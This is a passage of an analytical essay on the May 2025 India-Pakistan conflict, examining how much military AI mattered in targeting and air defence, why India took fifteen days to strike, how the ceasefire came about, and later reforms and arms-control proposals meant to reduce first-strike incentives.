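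It is also uncertain how close the fighting came to nuclear forces. Nur Khan is just over a mile from Pakistan's nuclear planners at the Strategic Plans Division. Clary found almost no evidence for rumours that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base, and the Indian Air Force denied having done so. Ladwig, writing nine months later and citing a Swiss study, reports that satellite images confirm strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha air bases. Pakistan reputedly keeps some of its warheads in the complex near Sargodha, but there is no evidence that India was aiming at them.

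Before any of this happened, US officials received intelligence that CNN described as alarming. Vice President JD Vance, who had called the war "fundamentally none of our business" on 8 May, then telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, at about 9:30 pm Indian time on 9 May. The content of the intelligence is not public, but Clary thinks it could have concerned preparations to fire conventional missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. Pakistan's one overt nuclear signal, the announced meeting, came the next morning and lasted about three hours. Clary judges that both sides signalled less with their nuclear weapons than they had in many earlier crises.

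### What AI did

India gave its main account of its military AI five months after the fighting. On 6 October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the conflict, told reporters that AI had shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he said the system that drew on 26 years of Pakistani records was 94 per cent accurate in predicting where along the border a particular machine, such as a gun or a missile unit, would be.

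That figure could describe a very useful system or a modest one. Suppose Pakistan had 200 guns along a stretch of border. If the software named 50 positions and 47 of them held a gun, it would be 94 per cent accurate but would have missed 153 guns. If it found 188 of the 200, it would also be 94 per cent accurate, even if it listed hundreds of empty positions. In ThePrint's report of the briefing, Sahni did not say which measure he meant or how many predictions the army had checked.

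Sahni said the army also brought together 23 applications to give commanders a single picture of the battle. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), small language models helped collate the data, AI helped review the previous three hours, and heat maps helped the joint control centre decide where to send resources. One application forecast the wind up to 48 hours ahead for gunners firing extended-range artillery. Sahni said people stayed in control of decisions.

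These tools suit artillery and staff work better than a campaign against air bases, because the Indian Air Force already knew where bases such as Nur Khan were. Predicting gun positions would have helped most along the Line of Control in Kashmir, where firing killed more than 50 people, possibly most of those who died in the conflict. If AI changed the fighting anywhere, it was probably there rather than in the air war.

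India's other well-known system is Akashteer, the army's air-defence network. A contributor to South Asian Voices describes it as fully AI-powered and autonomous, and Kashmir Life reported that India's state broadcaster called it an "AI war-cloud". Ladwig describes it more plainly, saying that Akashteer and a similar air force network merged data from cameras, radars, electronic listening posts and civilian reports into one live picture of the sky. Soldiers then brought down many of the small drones with jamming and upgraded old anti-aircraft guns. Ladwig cites estimates of more than 300 Pakistani drones in the first big raid and about 600 in the second, so this was a real achievement. But it was a defensive one, and merging data from many sensors does not necessarily require AI.

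Writers disagree about how much AI mattered in the conflict. The contributor to South Asian Voices says the two countries used AI targeting to strike major cities and military bases. An article in The Jerusalem Post says AI had a central, openly declared role on both sides. Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, calls India's AI systems pivotal to making rapid decisions and avoiding uncontrolled escalation, but finds no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely. He also accepts India's report that its air assets suffered no significant damage, which is hard to reconcile with the wreckage of its jets. Clary explains the whole conflict without mentioning AI. Ladwig attributes the precision of India's strikes to surveillance, decoys and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target.

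There is less evidence for a large AI role than the number of articles suggests. The articles repeat the same figures of 23 applications, 26 years of records and 94 per cent, which match what Sahni told reporters. India has not published how long its army took to hit a target with and without the software, a comparison that would show how much time AI saved.

Pakistan's most effective targeting probably depended on data links. Its Chinese-made J-10C fighters carried PL-15 missiles, which can hit aircraft far beyond the pilot's sight. Ladwig describes a theory that the fighters kept their radars off while a Swedish-made early-warning aircraft guided the missiles, leaving Indian pilots very little time to react. The Modern War Institute at West Point calls the evidence that the Swedish aircraft worked with the Chinese jets circumstantial. Muhammad Waqas Haider, a former Pakistan Air Force officer,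 goes further in Small Wars Journal's *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), writing that a common network joined ground radars, early-warning aircraft and data from space, and that Pakistan's pilots fired from much farther away than Indian planners had thought the missile could reach. If he is right, India could not have seen Pakistan's targeting advantage until it lost aircraft.

China's role is hard to establish. Sahni spoke of "overt and covert support" from China. *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, from CAPSS, a Delhi institute that studies air power, states that Pakistan appeared to receive live satellite intelligence and AI-backed targeting help. In South Asian Voices, the same contributor examined the Pakistan Air Force's AI centre and found research exchanges with China but no sign of shared operational systems or live data links. China could still have passed on intelligence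 by other routes. If it did, any Indian lead over Pakistan might last less than a week.

### Fifteen days

Under Modi, India has responded with force to three attacks in Kashmir, and it waited longest before the response in which it used AI most heavily.

| Attack | Indian response | Delay | Form of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, 18 September 2016, 19 soldiers killed | 29 September | 11 days | Ground raids across the line dividing Kashmir |
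| Pulwama, 14 February 2019, 40 paramilitary police killed | 26 February | 12 days | One air strike, near Balakot |
| Pahalgam, 22 April 2025, 26 civilians killed | 7 May | 15 days | Nine sites in one night, then three more days of fighting |

The delay before India struck did not shrink across the three cases, though three are too few to establish a trend and the 2025 operation was much larger than the others. The strikes of 7 May took 25 minutes, or 23 according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, about a thousandth of the time that had passed since the massacre.

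*The Velocity Gap Between Pakistan and India* (Raman, 2026) attributes the rest of India's delay to fragmented institutions rather than hesitation. In Raman's view, India's leaders agreed early that they would respond, and its intelligence services quickly decided who was responsible. They then had to turn that private confidence into a case that would stand up at home and abroad. Different offices handled the intelligence, the diplomacy, the joint planning by the three armed services, and the political and legal checks, and they had few ways to work in parallel.

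His claim that India spent two weeks preparing evidence for the public is open to doubt, because India published remarkably little of it. Clary calls the information linking Pakistan to the Resistance Front scarce, and adds that most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway because of Pakistan's record of supporting militants. India's investigators did not reach their more specific finding, that the Pakistani gunmen belonged to the group Lashkar-e-Taiba, until late June. Haider, whose service in Pakistan's air force gives him a stake in the conclusion, argues that India had decided to attack before it had the evidence. The dates do suggest that India spent more of the fortnight on diplomacy and planning than on establishing who was responsible. Ladwig reports that military headquarters considered several options and settled the targets and the timing in early May.

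Faster software could have shortened the planning, but not the time spent persuading foreign governments or the time ministers took to choose between options. If AI had saved the planners two days and nobody had used the time for anything else, India would have struck on the thirteenth day instead of the fifteenth, still a longer delay than in 2016 or 2019.

The delay also gave Pakistan time to prepare. Pakistani officials closed religious schools in their part of Kashmir and, according to press reports, reduced the number of people at likely targets. Clary therefore doubts that many militants were in the buildings India hit. If India had valued its ability to find and strike people quickly, it would not have given them two weeks to leave.

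### Looking for a window

A government acting because of a window should behave differently from one that wants to punish an attack. The table lists the behavior expected under each motive.

| Motive | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India uses a temporary lead (window of opportunity) | An attack at the moment of greatest advantage, by surprise if possible | An attack 15 days after a massacre, with Pakistan expecting it |
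| India stops Pakistan's growth (preventive war) | Early strikes on Pakistan's newest weapons, and a campaign that lasts until they are gone | First strikes that spared Pakistan's forces, then limited damage to bases, then a ceasefire |
| Pakistan escapes its own exposure (window of vulnerability) | A Pakistani attack on India's forces before India's lead grows | Pakistan waited for India to strike |
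| India punishes Pakistan | Prominent targets, tolerance of delay, and an end once India has made its point | All three |

The strikes on the air bases fit preventive war better than anything else India did. On the morning of 10 May, Indian missiles hit a maintenance hangar for F-16 fighters at Jacobabad and a hangar at Bholari that housed early-warning aircraft. Ladwig thinks India wanted to weaken Pakistan's air force selectively. But a state trying to stop a rival's rise would need to do lasting damage, and satellite images taken on 11 May already showed repairs to the runway at Sargodha. The analyst Jeffrey Lewis judged that the bases had suffered some damage but nothing that would disable them.

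India also faced no deadline to attack before Pakistan grew too strong. By Haider's account, Pakistan completed its purchase of the J-10C fighters and about 240 PL-15 missiles in 2021. To fight before Pakistan had those weapons, India would have had to act four years earlier. No Indian leader is on record as warning in April or May 2025 that Pakistan would soon be too strong to punish.

By the last day of the conflict, India had created an advantage for itself. Its drones had destroyed radars on 8 and 9 May, clearing the way for larger strikes. Haider cites the Swiss study's finding that India controlled the air over parts of Pakistan by 10 May and did not exploit it. Pakistan would have replaced its radars and repaired its runways within weeks or months, so India was stronger on 10 May than it could expect to be later. This was a window in the strict sense, and India accepted a ceasefire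 that afternoon.

Haider attributes India's restraint to Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons. India may also have been running low on precision weapons, since Ladwig lists the depth of its stocks among the conflict's lessons. Or it may not have known how badly it had damaged Pakistan's defences. On any of these explanations, a military advantage over a nuclear-armed state was not enough to keep India fighting.

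General Anil Chauhan was India's chief of defence staff, its most senior military officer, during the conflict. Deshpande (2026) interviewed him after he retired, in *The political resolve was to do something big*. The title quotes Chauhan, who went on to say that India meant to teach Pakistan a lesson. He also spoke of rejecting Pakistan's "nuclear blackmail" and of treating terrorist attacks as acts of war. These statements describe punishment and deterrence. Chauhan was speaking a year later and had a reputation to protect, but if he had acted to forestall a growing danger, he would have had good reason to say so.

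An earlier remark by Chauhan better supports the looser version of the claim, that new technology makes leaders expect an easy war. On 26 August 2025, he said governments had become more willing to use force because "political objectives today can be achieved by short duration conflicts" (Peri, 2025). In terms of Powell's model, he was saying that leaders now expect war to destroy a smaller share of the stakes. But he was speaking three months after the conflict and about governments in general, so the remark does not show what Modi's cabinet believed on 6 May.

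If India's leaders did expect to lose little by going to war, long-range weapons are a likelier reason than AI. In 2019 Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, which left India with a hostage to recover during its military response. In 2025 both sides fought with cruise missiles, glide bombs and drones, and there is no evidence that a crewed aircraft from either country entered the other's airspace. India had never before used cruise missiles against Pakistan. With these weapons, a cabinet can order strikes deep inside Pakistan with much less risk that its pilots will be captured.

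### To respond, pre-empt and deter

India's explanation of the first strikes does not fit neatly into any of these categories. On the morning of 7 May, the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said intelligence showed that further attacks on India were impending. He said there was "a compulsion both to deter and to pre-empt" and that India had exercised its right to respond (Embassy of India, Hanoi, *Press briefing by India's Foreign Secretary accompanied by military officers*, 2025).

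To respond is to answer an attack that has already happened, to pre-empt is to stop one that is about to happen, and to deter is to discourage attacks that nobody has yet planned. One strike can do all three, and governments have good reasons to say theirs did. A claim of imminent danger makes it easier to argue self-defence under international law, while a promise to answer every attack is meant for Pakistan's army.

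Of the three, pre-emption fits worst, because Misri was warning of attacks by militants whom India believes Pakistan sends across the border, not by Pakistan's armed forces. The term makes sense if India treats those militants as an arm of the Pakistani state. But "impending" is vague, and no date or place for the next attack has become public. Pakistan also had time to move the militants out of the buildings before India struck. Clary reads the strikes more as a signal meant to coerce Pakistan than as an attempt to weaken the militant groups directly.

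India's strikes were mainly retaliation for the massacre at Pahalgam, and the other two purposes were secondary. India would probably have fired cruise missiles into Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army, even without warnings of further attacks. Most observers, Clary among them, expected a military response from the day of the killings, and the earlier attacks at Uri and Pulwama had each brought one. The same warnings without the massacre probably would not have led India to fire them.

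Deterrence brings the case closer to preventive war. Suppose Indian ministers believed that Pakistan's generals learned from each unanswered attack that they could sponsor another at little risk. India's ability to deter would then be shrinking, and acting at once would look better than waiting. This reasoning resembles Levy's, but Levy writes about declining relative power, and India's aircraft and missiles would have been as strong in June as in May whether it struck or not. The ministers would have feared losing a reputation. A definition of preventive war that covered reputations would include nearly every reprisal and would no longer distinguish the wars that a shift in power helps to explain.

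India kept using the same language as the fighting grew. In the High Commission of India, Colombo's *Foreign Secretary’s Statement* (2025), from the morning of 10 May, Misri blames Pakistan for every provocation and stresses that India acted "in response". But Pakistan's government had denied sending drones on the night of 7–8 May, so when Indian drones attacked air defences in Lahore the next morning, many Pakistanis saw a new and unprovoked attack rather than a response.

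### Why the fighting stopped

Restraint did much to limit the conflict before anyone mediated. India first struck militant sites and said publicly that it had avoided military ones. When it attacked radars on 8 May, it said its response matched Pakistan's in domain and intensity. Ground forces in Kashmir fired heavily but did not try to take territory. Clary concludes that both sides sometimes misjudged how the other would interpret a move, but neither escalated several steps further than it had intended.

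For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. She concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation, and that this confidence made them bolder with conventional weapons. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which limited war looks safer because nuclear war looks unlikely. The interviews took place after the crisis had ended well, which may have made it seem more controllable than it was at 3 am on 10 May.

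Mediation matters most in explaining when the conflict ended. At about 9 pm in Pakistan on 9 May, the Pakistani military's spokesman was still rejecting calls to de-escalate and promising to respond to India. The next morning, Pakistan's army was trying to telephone India's. In between, India had hit Pakistani air bases, Pakistan had fired its own missiles and could say it had struck back, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and offered American help in starting talks. These events came within about twelve hours, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. Clary thinks Pakistan probably decided to call before it knew what its missiles had hit.

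India denies that outsiders arranged the ceasefire, and it had said since 7 May that it would stop if Pakistan did. But the offer only became useful once Pakistan wanted to accept it, and Rubio carried the message. Raman thinks India's conventional strength would have won it more if the fighting had lasted, and he sees American pressure for quick stability as a help to the weaker side. Saima Afzal, writing in Asia Times, credits restraint, private channels and outside mediation.

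The last morning shows how slow that work was. Indian officials told parliament that Pakistan's director-general of military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 am and that the two did not speak until 1:15 pm. India said its officer was in meetings, and Clary suspects the government was deciding what he should say. Ladwig puts a second wave of Indian strikes at around 10 am. If both times are right, India attacked again after Pakistan had begun trying to call. The two officers agreed the ceasefire in another call at 3:30 pm, more than six hours after the first attempt.

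## How India and Pakistan have prepared for a faster war since 2025

The two officers who arranged an end to the fighting in May 2025 took more than six hours to do so. Both countries have since reorganised their forces to be able to start the next exchange much sooner. Their efforts to move faster date back to the winter of 2001–02, when India mobilised its army too slowly to use it.

### From Cold Start to rocket forces

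On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and ordered its largest mobilisation in 30 years. The armoured formations that would have led an invasion were based deep inside India and took about three weeks to reach the border. By then Pakistan's army was in position and American diplomats were trying to prevent a war. On 12 January 2002 President Pervez Musharraf promised to act against the militants. The two armies faced each other until October without going to war.

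In 2004 the Indian army outlined a plan that became known as Cold Start. About eight smaller battle groups, each with its own tanks, infantry and artillery, would attack within days of an order. Before other governments could step in, they would seize shallow strips of Pakistani land to bargain with, but they would stop short of threatening Pakistan's survival. The Indian government never publicly adopted the plan, and no army chief acknowledged it until General Bipin Rawat did in 2017.

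Pakistan took it seriously anyway. In 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile that could then reach 60 kilometres, far enough to hit an Indian armoured column that had crossed the border. Pakistan calls its wider posture full spectrum deterrence, which the Pakistani scholar Asma Shakir Khawaja describes in *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium* (The Friday Times, 2026) as keeping credible nuclear options at several levels to deny India the space for a full-scale conventional war. India's attempt to save three weeks thus helped produce a weapon that has to sit near the front, where its crew might have only hours before Indian forces found it.

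India's Cold Start doctrine was meant to let India attack before mediators could intervene. Indian planners feared that Washington would step in within days, not that Pakistan would grow stronger over the next few years. This resembles a window of opportunity because the chance to act passes, but neither side's strength changes in the meantime. Most South Asian thinking about speed since then has also focused on acting before mediators arrive.

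### Pakistan's new commands

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. In November it amended its constitution to create a chief of defence forces, a post that went to the army chief, Asim Munir. The new post replaced that of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a largely advisory role. Nuclear forces went to a separate strategic command. A new Defence Forces Headquarters plans operations and public messaging together.

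Raman, the retired Indian brigadier who blames India's slow response in 2025 on fragmented institutions, thinks these changes give Pakistan an advantage on the first day of a crisis. Before 2025, Pakistan's three services each controlled some of its long-range weapons. Now one commander, who reports to Munir, controls the ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and armed drones, so a single chain of command chooses targets, judges proportionality and orders strikes. India's BrahMos and Nirbhay cruise missiles, armed drones and air-launched weapons are still split among its army, navy and air force, and Raman estimates that coordinating them takes 24 to 48 hours. Pakistan could use that time to strike, call the strike proportionate and stop before India was ready to respond.

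He also thinks the separate nuclear command makes Pakistan quicker to use conventional missiles, since it can fire them without seeming to send a nuclear signal. Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, writes in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026) that although Pakistan has visibly separated its nuclear command, the chief of defence forces now controls both conventional and strategic forces. An Indian strike on his headquarters, meant to stop the rockets, would therefore also hit the top of the nuclear chain of command.

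### Whether a first-day lead is a window

Raman's figure of 24 to 48 hours is his own estimate, and the evidence from the 2025 fighting is mixed. He writes that Indian forces carried out their orders efficiently, and that the long delay came before the orders were given. On the last night, India attacked Nur Khan air base about three hours after its defences appear to have shot down a Pakistani missile near Sirsa. Indian forces were already on alert, as they usually would be, because crises between the two countries tend to begin with an attack on Indian soil. The lag he describes would matter most if Pakistan struck when Indian forces were not on alert.

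Pakistan has political reasons not to fire first. Raman counts more than 60 contacts that Pakistan's lobbying firms arranged with American policymakers in April and May 2025, compared with four arranged by India's. Pakistan's message throughout was that it was showing restraint, and it would lose that argument if it fired first. It is more likely to use its Rocket Force to retaliate quickly. In 2025 Pakistan launched its main missile attack three days after India's first strikes, and next time it could do so the same night.

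The 24 to 48 hours are a first-strike advantage because they would recur in every crisis indefinitely. The window is the longer period in which Pakistan has a unified strike force and India does not. It opened as Pakistan's new command took shape and will close when India's services can fire under one authority.

Pakistan's lead looks too small to fight over. Raman says that the reforms change the pace of a crisis more than the balance of power, and that India still has eight times Pakistan's defence budget. If the lead raises Pakistan's chance of getting its way by five percentage points and India matches it in two years, a patient state in Powell's bargaining model fights only if war would destroy less than about 4.8 per cent of the stakes. A one-in-twenty risk of nuclear war would raise the expected loss above that, even if the conventional fighting destroyed nothing.

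Pakistan gained this lead by changing who gives orders, and very little of it comes from AI. Software that finds a target in a minute does not shorten the day a committee needs to agree on it. A single command can make better use of fast software, though, because one staff can work from one set of data.

Raman wants India to prepare evidence, legal advice, military plans and diplomacy in parallel, so that authorisation takes hours instead of days. The chief of defence staff could temporarily direct all three services once ministers had approved action, and a new Joint Strike Command would control their long-range conventional weapons in a crisis. India would also keep people in Washington ready to make its case from the first hour.

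These reforms would close Pakistan's window but create other reasons to attack. Once India sets a date for the new command, Pakistan will know when its lead is due to end, which gives it a small reason to use that lead sooner. After that date neither side would have a window, but both could strike within hours, and each would have more to gain from going first. In the earlier example of two equally strong states in a war that destroys a tenth of the stakes, raising the first-strike advantage from five points to ten cut the suspicion needed to justify an attack from 38 per cent to 5 per cent. Each side's single headquarters for conventional missiles would also be a tempting first target.

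Raman insists that India should still establish who was responsible before it fires, and he wants civilians to keep control. But hours leave little time to establish responsibility. India took two days to admit that the missile that landed at Mian Channu was its own. After Pahalgam, Indian police linked the suspects to Lashkar-e-Taiba within days, but investigators did not announce until late June that they had identified the gunmen as Pakistani members of the group. His proposal for Washington carries none of these risks. If India's main loss in 2025 was that foreign governments heard Pakistan's account first, diplomats with good access could repair much of that damage without India firing any sooner.

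### What India has changed

India's largest change is that its ministers committed themselves in 2025 to retaliating for future terrorist attacks. After the ceasefire, Prime Minister Modi said India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms and would not distinguish between militants and the governments that sponsor them. India had retaliated with force before, and *India-Pakistan Relations, Operation Sindoor 2.0* (Chawla, 2026) dates that practice to the Uri attack of 2016. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) describes a doctrine of answering all terrorist attacks with strikes on Pakistan, and urges India to abandon it.

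Such a promise saves time because the cabinet no longer has to debate whether to respond, only whom to blame. Akram calls Pakistan's corresponding rule "quid pro quo plus", under which each reply goes one step higher than the attack that provoked it. He also expects any new fighting to start at the level the last round reached. In 2025, foreign governments had 18 days to intervene between the Pahalgam killings and the strikes on air bases. If both countries did what they now say they would, missiles could be hitting air bases on the second day.

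India's military reorganisation lags behind its rhetoric. The army announced in July 2025 that it was forming brigades called Rudra, which put tanks, infantry, artillery and drones under one commander, much as Cold Start's battle groups would have done. India has discussed theatre commands, which would place all three services in a region under a single officer, since the 1999 Kargil war. Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026) quotes the defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, as saying in October that a blueprint was awaiting approval "at the highest level". The cabinet's security committee had not yet approved it.

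An Indian rocket force is further off. *Army Set To Boost Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Singh said in April 2026 there was a case for a conventional missile force, citing the Iran war and Pakistan's new command. The government has told its defence research agency to license missile technology to private companies, and a ministry source expected this to extend to conventional ballistic missiles and the Astra air-to-air missile. One state-owned company still makes most of these weapons. Kumar's article includes an American estimate that Iran had fired more than 2,000 ballistic missiles since February, so the size of India's stockpile may matter more than the speed of its first salvo.

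Other Indian priorities follow the losses of 2025. The government concluded that it needed proper defences against ballistic missiles and longer-range air-to-air missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Does India need stand-off missiles or more fighter jets?* (2026). In June, General Upendra Dwivedi, then army chief, named real-time surveillance from many sensors and long-range precision fire among his top priorities in an interview with Rana (*Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge*, 2026). In November, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, asked air force commanders for sharper surveillance and an "element of surprise" (Hindustan Times, *At IAF commanders' meet, Rajnath calls for sharper surveillance, 'element of surprise'*, 2026).

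India's defence ministry set up a Defence AI Council and an agency to run AI projects in 2019. After the May 2025 fighting, the armed forces adopted a roadmap for putting AI into operations over the following year, according to South Asian Voices. On 27 October 2026 the Indian company Sarvam announced an agreement with the headquarters that coordinates the three services. Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists decision support, target acquisition and merging data between sensors and weapons among the priorities, with people overseeing operational decisions. All three services would use the same models, which could ease the coordination problem Raman describes even before a theatre command exists, although officers from the three services would still have to agree on who fires.

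The agreement was only five weeks old at the start of December, so it is evidence about intentions. *Examining AI-Enabled Kill Chain Systems in Modern Warfare* (Tiwari 2026), a paper from a military-backed think tank in Delhi, calls India a "beginner-level player" compared with Israel, though it praises the country's start-ups and its Akashteer air-defence network. Tiwari wants India to build an Israeli-style system to deter militants. This fits India's declared policy, because a government that has promised to respond to every attack needs a supply of targets.

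Less is publicly known about Pakistan's military AI than India's. APLN describes a February 2026 air force exercise, Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions over an AI-enabled network while facing jamming. Pakistan's army is investing in drones and in AI for surveillance, mainly to offset India's growing technological advantage.

### Alarms without a war

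By late November 2026 the two countries had not fought again on the scale of May 2025, but they had several chances to.

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people, and the next day a suicide bomber attacked a court complex in Islamabad. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that week that no evidence immediately linked the two attacks. Indian police detained people in Kashmir. The Indian government called the explosion terrorism but did not strike Pakistan.

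That is the best test so far of India's promise, and the response was not automatic. Ministers could hold back because investigators traced the plot to people living in India, and the government did not publicly accuse Pakistan of ordering it. The need to establish blame, which Raman treats as a bottleneck, restrained India. One case cannot show that it would do so after a massacre like Pahalgam, where gunmen shot tourists and Indian officials blamed Pakistan almost at once.

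Exchanges of fire along the Line of Control in Kashmir have stayed small. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) lists press reports of exchanges in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir* reports that Indian troops in the Rajouri district opened fire late on Friday 17 July after seeing movement near the line, and drew return fire. The exchange lasted about two hours and did not escalate. The Russian news site Vesti, relaying India's NDTV, called it the first major breach of the ceasefire since 2025 and said that Indian soldiers had stopped militants from crossing.

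In August, Indian intelligence officials warned that Pakistan might stage a major provocation to distract its people from unrest at home. *Pakistan under pressure at home, India on alert for LoC provocation* (2026) quotes an unnamed official on this and reports that Pakistan had placed about 250 Chinese-made truck-mounted howitzers opposite India. These guns fire and drive off within minutes, so they would be hard for India's software to predict from 26 years of records. The article also mentions two recent attacks in Kashmir. India went on alert but did not retaliate across the border.

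Pakistan made a similar accusation against India in October, when its envoy warned the United Nations that India was preparing a false-flag operation, an attack staged to look like Pakistan's work, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns UN of India's false flag op* (2026). Five days later, Pakistan condemned remarks by India's defence minister as a threat of aggression and promised a "forceful response" to any attack, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026).

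These charges, true or not, make the next crisis harder to manage. Each public has already heard that the other government will stage or provoke an attack for its own reasons, so each is less likely to believe the other's evidence. The motives the two governments allege are distraction and aggression, and neither accuses the other of planning to fight before its own strength declines.

### How each side describes the other's lead

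Indian writers think India is stronger than Pakistan overall but behind in some areas. Hindustan Times' *Pakistan’s military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (2026) argues that India keeps the military advantage but will have to modernise steadily to sustain it. Raman thinks Pakistan's lead is in the first two days of a war. Daily Pakistan's *India sees New Strategic Challenge as Pakistan advances Space Capabilities* (2026) reports that in late November India's chief of defence staff pointed to Pakistan's progress in space, made with Chinese help. Better satellites would help Pakistan find Indian aircraft and missile batteries. Bommakanti (2026), in *Post Sindoor*, argues that the 2025 fighting convinced Pakistan's leaders to build up their conventional forces, which suggests that Pakistan, too, thinks India is ahead.

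Pakistani writers stress India's nuclear readiness and its confidence. Akram says India now keeps missiles in sealed canisters and has put nuclear warheads on submarine-launched missiles, and that this allows it to launch a pre-emptive strike as well as a second strike. Outside estimates give him some support, since Kristensen and Korda think 12 Indian warheads may be kept with their launchers. Lieutenant General Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, claims India's long-range missiles threaten Western capitals too. Hussain (2026) reports in *India's missile program has wider ambitions* that Jamil calls Pakistan's restraint in 2025 a deliberate choice and promises a "decisive and comprehensive" reply next time. Areej (2026) warns in *India's Precision Paradox*, a Pakistan Observer column, that a state that relies on technology for dominance can come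 to see war as more predictable than it is.

Akram writes that India has no prospect of coercing or defeating Pakistan, and that Pakistan's new Fatah missile force can reach all of India's military facilities. But the Fatah-4 cruise missile that Pakistan tested in September 2025 had an announced range of 750 kilometres, too short to reach bases in southern India.

None of these writers argues for fighting now because the odds will be worse later. The Indians who worry about losing an edge recommend new commands and factories, while Akram thinks war is not an option, as his title says. If fear of worse odds later were driving policy, a few officials or columnists on either side should be making that argument in public. Cabinets may still reason this way in private, as Pakistan's did in 1965.

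Both sides do show confidence about the next round. In July 2026 India's new army chief, General Dhiraj Seth, told officers to be ready for "Operation Sindoor 2.0" against Pakistan and a similar operation against China, according to *Op Sindoor 2.0 and Op Snow Leopard 2.0* (2026). In September General Chauhan, by then retired, warned that new defence pacts could make Pakistan overconfident (Rana, 2026, *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’*). The Indian journalist Sushant Singh writes in Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) that each military came out of the four days of fighting believing it had total control of escalation. If India and Pakistan both expect to do well in a war, they may fail to find a settlement even though neither fears decline.

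### Making speed less tempting

Van Evera recommends transparency, limits on weapons that favour surprise attack, and strong defences to counter first-strike advantages and windows of opportunity and vulnerability. India and Pakistan already have treaties that provide some transparency, but these date from a time when war was slower.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
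| Nuclear installations, signed 1988 | Neither side attacks the other's listed nuclear facilities; they exchange lists every January | Air bases, headquarters and mobile launchers |
| Military exercises, 1991 | Advance notice of large exercises | Missile and drone units that can fire with little preparation |
| Ballistic-missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice of a test | Cruise missiles and drones |
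| Nuclear-weapon accidents, 2007 | Prompt notice of an accident involving a nuclear weapon | Accidents with conventional missiles, such as the one of March 2022 |

India and Pakistan have kept their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations through every crisis since it took effect, and they exchanged lists of those installations again in January 2026. Adding cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement on notice of ballistic missile tests would be an obvious next step, because both countries now plan to fire cruise missiles early in a war. But India would then have to announce tests of missiles that it also develops with China in mind, while China would not have to notify India of its own tests. Sharing more information about launcher locations would reassure a government that fears a surprise attack, but it would also show that government where to aim. Pakistan, as the weaker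 side, has more to lose if its launchers are found.

India and Pakistan could start limiting fast weapons by keeping short-range launchers away from the border. If Pakistan kept its Nasr launchers 200 kilometres back, they would have to drive 140 kilometres before they could hit anything in India. The drive would take three and a half hours at 40 kilometres an hour and would show up in satellite images. India could do the same with its shorter-range rockets. This would not limit missiles that can already reach across the border from their garrisons, which are the ones both sides are buying. Pakistan proposed a wider restraint agreement in 1998, but India turned it down, partly because it left out China.

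Defences reduce the incentive to strike first only if they don't also help an attacker. The missile shield India wants would protect its air bases, but Pakistan could see it as a way to intercept whatever missiles survived an Indian first strike. Concrete shelters don't raise that concern. If 24 fighters stand in the open and each missile destroys two, 12 missiles can destroy them all. With each fighter in its own shelter, the same 12 missiles can destroy at most 12. Shelters, spare runways and repair crews all reduce what either side gains by firing first, and a government can take these measures without its rival's agreement. Paying for this would be difficult, especially for Pakistan, and generals who have just been promised a rocket force may not want to spend money on shelters.

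India and Pakistan have hotlines, but these have worked badly under pressure. Singh notes reports that the link between the two directors-general of military operations suffered disruptions at critical moments in May 2025. Even when the line was open, the Indian officer took four hours to come to the telephone. Crisis Group recommends a high-level back channel, since the two countries lack full diplomatic relations. Sahar Khan proposes a drone hotline with agreed ways of working out whose drone was involved. A better line would help little if the officers using it lacked permission to speak, so each government could authorise its duty officer in advance to say a few things, such as that a missile in flight is unarmed and was fired by mistake. Governments dislike giving such permission because the officer would be admitting fault before any minister had heard of the problem.

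On AI in targeting, South Asian Voices suggests that the two sides agree on categories of especially sensitive target, check any target that could have a nuclear role against several sources, and regularly delete old target data. But each side would be tempted to put its most valuable conventional units on a shared list. An agreement on targets would also not have prevented one accidental strike in 2025. According to Singh, Chauhan disclosed in August 2026 that an Indian loitering munition hunting for radars at Sargodha had run out of endurance and hit a hill there. The hill was in the Kirana range, which has links to Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Pakistan had to guess what the impact meant while other Indian weapons were still arriving.

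India could program such weapons to avoid sensitive areas and to come down somewhere harmless when their power runs low. It could do this without a treaty, but Pakistan might then move its radars into the areas they avoid.

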